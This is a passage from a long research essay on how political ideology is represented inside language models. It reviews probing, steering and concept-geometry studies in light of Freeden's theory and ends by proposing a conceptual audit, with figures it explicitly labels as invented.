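| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about them from the left and right of the relevant axis. They trained probes on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, the best probes correctly classified 92% to 96% of new statements, averaged across the four axes. The separate probes also worked better than a single left–right probe on statements from other sources, including the quiz itself.

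Hu and colleagues treat a link between a left-wing concept and a right-wing one as a confusion to remove. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the directions for equality and authority had a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17, which they describe as successful disentangling. The early correlation may arise because "regulation" was among the keywords for both concepts and early layers respond largely to wording.

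They also found that statements about markets overlapped with statements about liberty, and they again call this a confusion. But Nora thinks liberty means control over one's own property, so this overlap is the main point of her politics. Freeden would regard it as part of what distinguishes one kind of liberalism. The quiz puts liberty on the left and markets on the right, so a researcher who follows it will classify Nora's central belief as an error. Adding axes makes the score more detailed, but each axis still relies on a single meaning for the words at its ends.

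A probe's success doesn't show that the model divides politics the way the labels do. Kim and colleagues scrambled the DW-NOMINATE scores with a wave-shaped formula, sin(10y), so that politicians close together on the original scale could end up far apart. No political theory would produce such a scale, but a probe on the best attention head in Llama 2 still predicted the scrambled scores with a correlation of 0.55.

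### Other tasks and other countries

If the direction represents ideology in general, steering along it should also affect political tasks other than writing essays. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that steering affected judgements of bias much more than simulated votes. A longer version of the study (Zhang, 2026) describes three tasks with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

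The first task was to decide whether 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it label more of them conservative, as a committed progressive might. Qwen mostly did the same. In Llama 3.1, the direction of the effect depended on how many attention heads Zhang steered. The correlations were often close to 1 or −1, but each was calculated from only a few steering strengths and shows how regular the effect was, not how large.

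In the second task, Llama 2 chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while playing a liberal or a conservative. The liberal persona kept choosing Biden however Zhang steered the model. The conservative persona was erratic, and steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. The persona instruction may have overridden the steering, or votes may depend on other directions. In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite statements neutrally. Steering it to the left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", and steering it strongly to the right soon produced incoherent text.

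Zhang also took a probe trained on politicians' names and applied it to pictures, using a model that processes both text and images. The probe's average scores for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. The model may simply have recognised the faces, and Zhang accepts that the direction probably mixes ideology with recognition of politicians and parties.

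The direction also fits some countries better than others. When Kim and colleagues applied their American probe to 411 parties in other countries, the overall correlation was 0.53. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries.

New training data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) trained new probes on 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament, using scores that other researchers had estimated from the members' votes. The table's last column comes from a control in which the model only had to reverse the letters of an American politician's name.

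| Model | US Congress, 2019–21 | European Parliament | Reversing US names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.415 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.458 | 0.692 |

Probes for American politicians from the same years as the European data did almost as well as those for 2019–21, so the age of the data can't explain the gap. More likely, the models were trained on less text about European politicians, or left and right mean something different in a parliament with members from 15 countries. The same attention heads tended to be the most informative for both legislatures, so the models may represent the two kinds of politics partly in the same place.

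In the control task, the models reversed the letters of each politician's name. This requires no political opinion, but the probes could still rank the politicians fairly well from the activations. In all three models, the activations contained more information about Americans' politics during this spelling task than about Europeans' politics when the model was asked for a political statement. Much of what these probes detect seems to be knowledge of who each politician is.

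### Recognising a view and holding it

A probe that separates Republican from Democratic tweets shows that the model's activations differ between the two kinds of text, as they would have to in any model that predicts political writing well. It doesn't show which party's views the model favours, if either.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B wrote an essay summarising the arguments for immigration and then those against it. A probe applied to each token gave liberal readings in the first part and conservative ones in the second. The readings followed the view the model was describing at each point, and it would make little sense to interpret the shift as a change in the model's own views.

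Average readings have the same problem. Tam's follow-up study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 84 prompts, some political and some on subjects such as cooking steak. Nearly all the scores were on the Republican side. Their average was 0.169, which, taken literally, is more Republican than the average Republican tweet (0.080). Yet the model wrote balanced summaries of the political topics.

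Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features, to see where these scores came from. One feature responded to formal text with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets. The largest part of the score was a constant, 0.114, that didn't depend on the prompt. Tam attributes it to the average position of congressional tweets, but that doesn't quite fit, because even the Republican tweets had a lower average. A probe's zero point depends on its training texts and needn't correspond to political neutrality.

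A model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, notes that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases where the model had just given a wrong one. The same may be true of political probes. A head in layer 26 of Llama 2 predicted DW-NOMINATE scores with a correlation of 0.84, but when Kim and colleagues steered only the heads from layer 22 onwards, the slant of the model's essays hardly changed. Those heads may carry political information that the model no longer uses, though steering so late also leaves few layers in which a change can take effect.

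### How far steering answers the objection

Steering shows that a direction can influence what a model writes. Llama 2's essays became more conservative as Kim and colleagues increased the strength of steering in the earlier and middle layers, which would not have happened if the model didn't use the information there.

But steering can't show whether a direction represents a belief or an impersonation. If a direction represents "what a Republican would say", adding more of it should produce that kind of text whether or not the assistant agrees. The text in *The Amplifying Mirror* often looks like impersonation. When pushed to the right, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the remark to a Republican congressman. When asked what the American Dream means today, it described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates if pushed to the left and a *Federalist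 Radio Hour* episode if pushed to the right. Tam could find no source for many of the quotations. The model seems to have been continuing partisan documents and inventing speakers for them.

The effect also depends on post-training. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam pushed a base model and its post-trained version along the same individual features. When pushed along a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model calmly described their aims. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected partisan knowledge from the model's writing without erasing it. The disconnection can't be complete, because in the earlier study, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction changed its text. Still, it would be odd to say the post-trained model holds the base model's opinions just because both have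 the same features.

Removing a direction is a better test of endorsement than adding to it. If a model's default support for a policy depended on the direction, that support should weaken when the direction is removed, and Tam found this only for some prompts. A probe for endorsement would also need different labels, based on what the assistant itself favours when nobody has asked it to speak for someone else, with the topic and the quoted opinions kept the same. Han and colleagues came closer to this by taking directions for values from a model's default answers, although those directions overlapped with the ones for values the model had been told to express.

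Even a successful test of this kind would leave out the reasons for a position. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 a factual summary of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 American law supporting nuclear energy that the model couldn't have known about from training. The model supported the law whether it was steered left, steered right or not steered at all. When steered left, it praised the law for reducing emissions and helping communities harmed by pollution, and when steered right, it argued that the country should stop relying on Russia and China for energy. A questionnaire would have recorded the same answer each time. Steering along the probe's direction changed the reasons, but the probe's score is a single number between left and right, so it doesn't show that one argument rests on fairness and the other on national security.

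## Measurements of how concepts relate to one another inside a model

Researchers measure which concepts a model connects by finding a direction for each concept inside the model and comparing the directions. Freeden argues that concepts get their meaning from neighbouring concepts, so these comparisons fit his theory better than a score does.

### Ten pairs of opposites

A semantic axis is a direction in activation space built from pairs of opposite words, such as good and bad or great and terrible. To get an activation for a word, researchers put it into a few short prompts, such as a request to define it, and average the results. They subtract the activation for each negative word from the activation for its opposite, then average the ten differences:

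a = (1/10) Σ (pⱼ − nⱼ)

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the activations for the positive and negative words in pair j. Using only one pair would be risky because every word has associations unrelated to the intended contrast. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) notes that axes with a single word at each end can be unstable because they depend on which words the researcher picks.

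Cosine similarity measures how closely two axes, a and b, align. The formula is cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a||b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of a. A value of 1 means the axes point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the good–bad axis were (3, 4) and the collective–individual axis were (5, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 15, and both axes have length 5, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6. If a different prompt changed the collective–individual axis to (4, −3), the products would be 12 and −12, which add to 0, so the cosine would be 0. Moving a word along that axis from individual towards collective would then bring it no closer to good.

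Real activations have thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.29 is far larger than that, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the two axes are mostly different.

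### Comparison with human ratings

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested whether these angles match the associations people make. In a survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard, free–unfree and equal–unequal. Each person rated only some of the words, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers built axes for 32 of the scales in two Llama and two Qwen models.

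In the Llama models, words' positions along an axis correlated with their average human ratings, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on the axis. The relationships between axes also generally matched those between human ratings. For example, if people tended to rate the same words as beautiful and soft, the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes generally pointed in similar directions inside the models.

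An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found the same pattern in the word vectors that a model starts from, before it takes context into account. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations. When the researchers applied a transformation that removes much of the overlap between directions, the match with human ratings became about 20% weaker. This result suggests that some overlaps carry meaning, whereas Hu and colleagues treated overlaps between political concepts as confusions to remove.

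Much of the overlap comes from a general contrast between good and bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 9%. The first component was close to good versus bad, so two axes may align just because each has a pleasant end and an unpleasant one.

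The angles also predict what happens when researchers steer the model. If two axes have a cosine of 0.6, moving a word one unit along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved each word along one axis and asked the model to rate it on another, for example by pushing "piano" towards beautiful and asking whether a piano is more soft or hard. The effects on the second rating were roughly proportional to the cosines. Both these side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

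The researchers altered only the activations for the word itself, not those for the final token, which directly produce the answer, so the change had to pass through the rest of the model's processing to affect the rating. This makes it less likely that steering merely forced a particular word into the answer.

These comparisons use average ratings, so they work best where people largely agree. If half the population thinks of equality as fair and the other half as levelling down, the average describes neither half. The 2025 study left out the liberal–conservative scale because people's ratings varied too much to give a reliable average. Freeden's theory is about this kind of disagreement, so testing it requires separate measurements for different points of view.

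### The same axes under two political personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, measured how concepts relate to one another inside eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican. For comparison, they also told it to respond as a helpful AI assistant and tested it with an empty system prompt. They built 33 axes anew under each condition and recorded activations for 9,493 common words.

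The table shows some of the largest changes in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the researchers examined most closely.

| Ends of the two axes | Cosine, liberal persona | Cosine, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and us (rather than them) | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective and good | 0.29 | Near 0 |
| Collective and successful | 0.38 | Near 0 |
| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
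| Hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Under the liberal persona, "collective" was close to "good", "strong", "successful" and "us". Under the conservative persona, its cosine similarity to each was between 0.02 and 0.07. The gender concepts changed in a similar way, but less. "Feminine" aligned weakly with "us" (0.19) under the liberal persona, and "masculine" aligned weakly with "strong" (0.18) under the conservative one.

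Most relations between concepts changed little. Across all 528 pairs of axes, the average difference between the two personas was about 0.10, and pairs such as "lawyer" and "attorney" stayed close under both. The personas seem to share a vocabulary but arrange part of it differently, roughly as Freeden would expect of rival ideologies in one country.

The rearrangement was similar in all eight models. For each model, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the conservative persona's 528 cosines from the liberal persona's. The resulting lists of differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, measured about three-quarters of the way through each network. The differences between the personas appeared only from around the middle of the network onwards. Because the models learned from largely similar text, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

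The researchers also compared the models with actual partisan writing. They trained separate word2vec models on about 69 million words each of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Word2vec, an older and much simpler method, places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. The differences between the two word2vec models correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the language models' personas. The researchers chose the word2vec settings after comparing several, so this figure may be somewhat inflated. Even so, a one-sentence instruction shifted the models' concepts in much the same direction as training on one side's writing would have.

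Steering had different side effects under different personas. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between cosines and side effects was highest when both were measured under the same persona.

| Cosines used for the prediction | Side effects, liberal persona | Side effects, conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona's | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

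Even the opposite persona's cosines predicted the side effects fairly well, because the two personas arrange the concepts in much the same way. But where the liberal persona connected two concepts more closely than the conservative persona did, steering along one usually had a larger effect on the other (r = 0.69). Unlike Kozlowski and Boutyline, the researchers steered at the final token, so the change went through less processing before it reached the answer.

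These results all concern personas that the researchers asked for. With an empty system prompt, "liberal" had cosines between −0.03 and 0.10 with "us", "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise". Yet the same model, without a persona, tended to endorse liberal positions on controversial subjects and challenge conservative ones. It seems that an assistant can favor one side's positions without associating that side's name with positive words, so measuring only how the model represents the word "liberal" would have missed the lean.

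### Readings that depend on the context

If a persona rearranges a model's concepts, a probe trained without the persona may give different readings when the model adopts it. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, then applied them unchanged under liberal and conservative personas. The probes remained accurate on other uncontroversial statements, with one modest exception. On controversial statements, the readings generally moved towards the persona's side. For moral choices that conservatives tend to defend, the probes' median probability of "acceptable" in Llama 3.1 8B ranged, depending on the type of probe, from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

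Even with a conservative persona, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change, which helps explain why the truth probes still rated many conservative claims as untrue. On disputed questions, these probes seem to measure roughly what the current persona would accept, which on ordinary questions is the same as what is true or decent.

Smaller changes of context also affect how models represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on prompts that ask whether a statement is correct, and concludes that the instruction changes the geometry. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context changes the direction and size of the vectors that represent truth, by amounts that vary by layer.

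A conversation can change the context without any instruction to adopt a persona. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for factuality on yes-or-no questions, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They tested it at different points in prewritten conversations, including one in which the assistant talked about being conscious and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

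The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout the conversation. On questions about the conversation's topic, the readings reversed, and the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", and that it should answer every question wrongly, had been enough to reverse a simpler probe. To rule this out as an explanation, Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data. The resulting direction did not reverse under that instruction, but it still reversed during the longer conversations.

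The researchers interpret the changes as role-play. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious model changed them much less than a conversation in which the model itself claimed to be conscious. The study covered only a few conversations, and they took most of their readings after the model had processed an answer, so they couldn't test whether the direction had caused the answer. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

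*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that a reversed reading doesn't show that a model has lost the information. If two properties always coincide in the training examples, those examples can't show which one the probe has learned. For the study of values, this means that a reading describes a model in a particular context. A map of the model's concepts made at the start of a conversation may be wrong by the end.

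### Partisan liking and disliking

The persona results have a simpler possible explanation. The conservative persona might just like conservatives, dislike liberals, and extend those feelings to every word it associates with either side, without thinking differently about hardness or collective life.

Several findings fit this explanation. The liberal–conservative axis changed by far the most, and Kozlowski and colleagues describe feeling towards the parties as the easiest difference to predict. Words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as did words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). With an empty prompt, the correlation was 0.02. Since many of the 33 axes have a pleasant end, a change in what the persona likes would change many cosines at once.

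It would also affect the correlations between models, because large changes weigh heavily in a correlation. Some of the cosines between the liberal–conservative axis and other axes changed by 0.76 to 1.00, while the average change was about 0.10. That axis is in 32 of the 528 pairs, and recalculating the figures of 0.84 and 0.64 without them would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

The published cosines allow a rough calculation for the word "hard", although Kozlowski and colleagues don't make it themselves. Under the conservative persona, hard aligns with conservative at 0.39 and conservative aligns with good at 0.47. If the persona liked hard things only because they seemed conservative, hard would align with good at about 0.39 × 0.47 = 0.18. The actual figure is 0.29. Removing the liberal–conservative direction from both axes leaves a cosine of

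(0.29 − 0.39 × 0.47)/√((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.13

The same calculation gives about 0.01 for the liberal persona. The difference between the personas shrinks from 0.31 to 0.12, so partisan liking could account for more than half of the original difference. For hard and strong, the difference shrinks from 0.29 to 0.14. These numbers come from one model, and the method may remove too much. If valuing toughness is part of being conservative, subtracting everything conservative also removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

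The results for "collective" are harder to explain by liking alone. The liberal persona connected "collective" with good, but the conservative persona connected neither "collective" nor "individual" with good. If the results had followed the pattern of the liberal–conservative axis, where the two personas are close to mirror images, the conservative persona would have connected "individual" with good about as strongly as the liberal persona connected "collective" with good. Liking could still explain the difference if the model associates "collective" with liberals but doesn't associate "individual" with conservatives.

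In models without a persona, the difference between left and right seems to be more than a difference between good and bad. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) represented concepts in five models by sets of directions and measured how much the sets overlapped. Positive and negative sentiment overlapped more with expressions of depression than with left and right. This is consistent with the near-zero cosines under an empty prompt, but it doesn't show what happens when a model plays a partisan.

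Partisan feeling may also be a realistic part of the simulation. Political labels were at the centre of Boutyline and Vaisey's belief network, so a persona organised around its own side's name would resemble real survey respondents. But this resemblance would be poor evidence of decontestation, because someone can support a party without having any particular idea of liberty.

### What the cosines leave out of Freeden's theory

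The measurements best match Freeden's idea that a concept's meaning depends on the concepts around it. "Collective" lies near strength and success under one persona but not under the other. The method could in principle distinguish Elias from Nora in the same way. Elias links liberty with equality, so a persona based on him should bring the free–unfree and equal–unequal axes closer together than one based on Nora.

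The cosine between two concepts is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one takes priority when they conflict, or which one shapes the meaning of the other. It therefore couldn't distinguish Elias from Tomas, who differs from him only in ranking welfare first. It also doesn't separate core concepts from peripheral ones. The axis that changed most in Llama 3.1 8B contrasts two political labels, not two core concepts.

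The axes are built from associations between words, so a cosine also leaves out the arguments that connect concepts, which are Freeden's starting point. The liberal persona associates "collective" with good, but this might reflect a belief that sharing protects the weak, a belief that common rules keep the peace, or the fact that liberals often praise collective action. These explanations would lead to different answers about a trade union that excludes immigrants, for example.

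The personas also cover little historical range. They are American, and the partisan writing that the researchers compared them with dates from 2016 to 2023. "Liberal" has long meant something different in much of Europe. Freeden explained the German and American abortion rulings by each country's past, which cosines from a single model would not reveal. Kozlowski and Boutyline mention research that trained word embeddings on texts from successive periods and used the angles between axes to track how people's ideas about gender and intelligence changed. Such comparisons could show that a concept had changed, but explaining the change would still require historical research.

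### Concepts without an opposite

A semantic axis needs two opposite ends, but many political concepts, such as property, welfare and rights, have no obvious opposite. Where a pair of opposites exists, using it as an axis assumes that the two concepts conflict. Freeden counts both individuality and sociability among the core concepts of liberalism, but an axis from individual to collective treats any movement towards one as a movement away from the other.

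Because the axis is a difference, it also does not show changes shared by both ends. If a persona moved both "collective" and "individual" the same distance towards good, pⱼ − nⱼ would stay the same, and so would its cosine with a fixed good–bad axis. The conservative persona's near-zero figure could mean that the persona is indifferent to both or values both equally.

An alternative is to compare a concept with its absence. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, collected answers that expressed each of 20 values from an extended version of Schwartz's theory, and neutral answers to the same questions. The average difference between the two sets of answers gave a direction for each value. They tested whether the angles between these directions matched Schwartz's circle, on which neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart. In a perfect match, the cosine would be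 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

The match with the circle was moderate in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the best method and 0.46 for simple averaging. After instruction tuning, these fell to 0.33 and 0.24. Abootorabi and colleagues see the fall as a loss of structure, but it might also reflect a different ordering of the same values, since Freeden's theory doesn't predict one fixed arrangement.

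In their experiments, directions trained to produce the desired answers steered the chosen value about as well as the averaged directions, but the angles between the trained directions had almost no relation to the circle. These directions also affected other values less predictably, whereas the averaged ones tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. A test of only the chosen value would have missed these differences, much as the ten policy questions failed to separate models A and B.

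Comparing concepts with the same neutral text can make unrelated concepts look related. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built directions for six unrelated properties of text, including tense and topic. When all six shared one set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between the directions was 0.53, because each direction partly represented the difference from those sentences. When each property had its own closely matched neutral sentences, the average fell to 0.01. Directions for six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, had an average cosine of 0.26 with matched sentences. This similarity might reflect something moral or just emotional intensity, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish the two.

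A political concept may also need more than one direction. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took tweets for and against four topics, found the 20 directions that best summarised them, and measured how much of the difference between supporters and opponents of a fifth topic lay within those directions. The share ranged from 30% to 74% across the five models. For positive and negative reviews of a new kind of product or service, it was higher in every model, at 43% to 96%. Being for something isn't always the left-wing or the right-wing position, which may explain part of the gap. But a researcher who gives equality a single axis should check whether that axis works for wages, schools and courts before treating equality as one concept.

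## How an audit based on conceptual structure could be built and tested

Nobody appears to have run a full morphological audit of a language model. Such an audit would map how a model's contested concepts fit together, then check whether the map predicts answers to new questions. Asghari and Biały came closest with their world of shapes, but they tested models' knowledge of Rawls and Nozick rather than the models' default answers.

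Jankowski, Schneider and Tepe (2022) provide a partial precedent from research on people. In *How stable are 'left' and 'right'?*, they used Freeden's theory to argue that the meanings of "left" and "right" change more readily in their peripheral concepts than in their core ones, and tested this with open-ended answers from two surveys of German parliamentary candidates. Researchers have tried most of the necessary methods on language models separately. A design that combines them is still a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

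### Choosing concepts and writing cases

The audit could start with four analysts of different politics, such as a libertarian, a socialist, a conservative and a liberal. They would agree on about eight contested concepts, including liberty, equality, order, welfare and property, and describe the main rival readings of each. An analyst working alone might leave out something that matters mostly to opponents, as a libertarian might forget custom, which is central to Margaret's idea of liberty. Each description should pass an "ideological Turing test": people who hold the view should accept it as their own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets this standard for Claude's explanations of political views, and it suits analysts equally well.

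For each concept, the analysts would write 20 short cases in which the answer depends on how the concept is read. One case for liberty might involve a shop assistant who can't afford to lose his job and whose employer wants him to work on Sunday. Nora would say he is free to refuse, and Elias would say he isn't. Cases are better evidence than definitions, because a model can recite a textbook definition of liberty without using it to judge anything.

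Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. The cases should test for ambiguity. If the shop assistant had some savings, two people who both understood liberty as independence might disagree about whether he was free, so a model's answer would reveal little about which meaning it uses.

Models trained to stay neutral are harder to audit. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss subjects like abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides, so direct questions about them would produce few verdicts. Most cases should therefore come from settings where people ask for advice and expect an answer, such as a workplace, a school or a residents' association. The model should also be allowed to answer "it depends", because a forced choice can make an unsettled view look settled.

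### Changing one thing at a time

The auditors would next ask the model for verdicts on 40 policies and test what those verdicts depend on. One way is to tell the model to use a different reading of a concept. If it normally treats poverty as a lack of liberty, the auditors might tell it to assume that people are free whenever nobody gives them orders, however poor they are. Since any extra instruction may change some answers, they would also run a control that restates the model's usual reading at the same length. If 14 of the 40 verdicts change under the new reading and 3 change under the control, the net effect is 11 verdicts, or 27.5 percentage points.

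The result can mislead in either direction. A model might change its verdicts merely because it follows instructions. Or it might accept the new definition and keep all its verdicts, because they still depend on poor people being unable to refuse, whatever that is called.

Auditors can avoid this dispute over words by changing the facts they give the model. Suppose a model supports free school meals. The auditors could tell it that the meals in a certain town reduce disorder but don't affect what children are able to do. They could then tell it instead that the meals increase what children are able to do but don't affect disorder. If the model's support falls only in the first case, that support probably rests on what the meals enable children to do.

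The auditors should also ask for the model's reasons in separate conversations. Stated reasons often don't match what drives a choice, so the auditors would record a justification only if changing the relevant fact also changed the verdict. Finally, they would present ten conflicts between each pair of concepts, using the meanings already established, to see which concept takes priority.

This procedure needs only one respondent, unlike a study of correlations. The auditors change one thing and observe what else changes, much as in Converse's dynamic definition of constraint.

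### Repeating the audit and drawing the network

The auditors would repeat all of this with ten wordings, in three languages, and with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 60 conditions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* attributes the values a model expresses to its parameters, prompt and reasoning together, and concludes that no single fixed set of numbers can describe them accurately. Levy Yeyati and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each language instead of pooling them. Contested concepts are especially difficult to translate. Spanish, for instance, uses *libertad* for both "liberty" and "freedom", so native speakers should write new cases rather than translate the English ones.

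The auditors could then draw a network in which arrows show dependence. An arrow from liberty to school meals would mean that support for the meals falls when the meals no longer make anyone more able to act, and a thicker arrow would mean a larger fall. The auditors might keep an arrow only if it appeared in at least 50 of the 60 conditions. They could find arrows between concepts by applying the same method to general principles, such as a duty to look after the sick.

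Before relying on such a network, the auditors should check that their method can find a structure that someone has deliberately created. A colleague could give a model a full description of Nora, Elias or Margaret and instruct it to answer as that person. The auditors would then try to match each network to the right persona using the networks alone. If they failed, they would have little reason to trust their network for the default assistant.

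If a model's parameters are public, the auditors could also build a direction for each concept and check whether the concepts with the strongest arrows between them have the largest cosines. They would have to use the same system prompt as in the rest of the audit, because even a generic prompt can change the result. Kozlowski and colleagues found almost no link between "liberal" and "good" words in Llama 3.1 8B with an empty prompt, but a correlation of r = 0.21 when they prompted the model to be a helpful AI assistant.

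The results also depend on where researchers read the activations. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over the user's whole prompt instead of using its last token, the differences between the liberal and conservative personas were about half as large, but their pattern was almost the same (r = 0.95). Comparing how the links rank would therefore be safer than comparing their sizes. Cosines could also show only that two concepts are linked, not which way the arrow between them points.

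### The eleventh question again

Models A and B, the imaginary pair that gave the same answers to ten policy statements, show what the audit could add. All figures in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic score, from −10 to 10 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Social score, from −10 to 10 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Cases in which poverty counts as a lack of liberty | 90% | 30% |
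| Fall in support when a policy no longer helps people to act | 55 points | 5 points |
| Fall in support when a policy no longer prevents disorder | 4 points | 60 points |
| Conflicts decided for liberty over order | 80% | 20% |

The eleventh question was whether people should lose their benefits for joining a peaceful but disruptive protest. The two models have identical compass scores, so those scores predict the same answer for both, while their networks predict different answers. Stopping the benefits would make the protesters less able to act but might discourage disruption. A simple forecast subtracts a model's dependence on liberty from its dependence on order, which gives 0.04 − 0.55 = −0.51 for A and 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 for B. If the auditors had found from other questions that P(yes) = Λ(4s), where s is this difference and Λ is the S-shaped curve used for ideal points, the chance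 of a yes would be about 12% for A and 90% for B.

The forecast for B relies on an assumption about consequences. B supports benefits for the sake of order, so it might answer no if it predicts that the cuts would cause more unrest. The auditors would have to ask B separately what effect it predicts. They would also have to write down their forecast before asking the eleventh question, because otherwise they could explain either answer afterwards.

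The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so a confident forecast gets a low score, which is better, only when it is right. A forecast of 50% for both models scores 0.25 whatever they answer. If A answers no and B answers yes, the networks' average score is about 0.01. If both answer no, it is 0.41, which is worse than the 50% forecast.

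### What the audit would have to show

A single question proves little, so the auditors would need perhaps 200 that they hadn't used to build the network. Some should be ordinary tasks, such as drafting a workplace rule or dividing a budget, because the aim is to predict what a model does as well as what it says about policy. Suppose the network predicts 156 of the 200 outcomes correctly and a two-number score predicts 140, including 30 that only the network predicts correctly and 14 that only the score does. The network's gain would be 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.3, which is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence in its favor.

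To make the comparison fair, the auditors should also calculate the rival score from the same answers used to build the network. A network built from thousands of answers should predict new answers better than a 62-item questionnaire, even if Freeden is wrong about concepts. The auditors could also give those thousands of answers to another language model and have it predict the new ones without a network. If it did as well as the network, the improvement would be due to the extra answers and not to the theory of structure.

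The network should help most on questions where two concepts that usually support the same policy support opposing ones, as liberty and order do in the protest case. A score may do just as well on questions that resemble the original 40. An average over all the questions could hide this difference, so the auditors should report results for the two kinds of question separately.

To test stability, auditors could draw one network from half of the conditions and another from the rest. If the strengths of the arrows in the two networks correlated at 0.7, the reliability of the full network would be 2 × 0.7/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.82. For the audit to compare models as well as describe them, two models' networks should also differ more from each other than one model's network differs between wordings.

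Agreement between analysts is easy to overstate. Eight concepts and 40 policies allow 320 arrows, most of which will be absent. If two analysts each marked 10% of them at random, they would still agree on 82%, mostly on arrows that both left out. A common correction for chance is κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is 0.82, so 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.44. The most informative comparison would be between analysts with opposing politics who read the same answers independently.

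### Cost, discretion and judges

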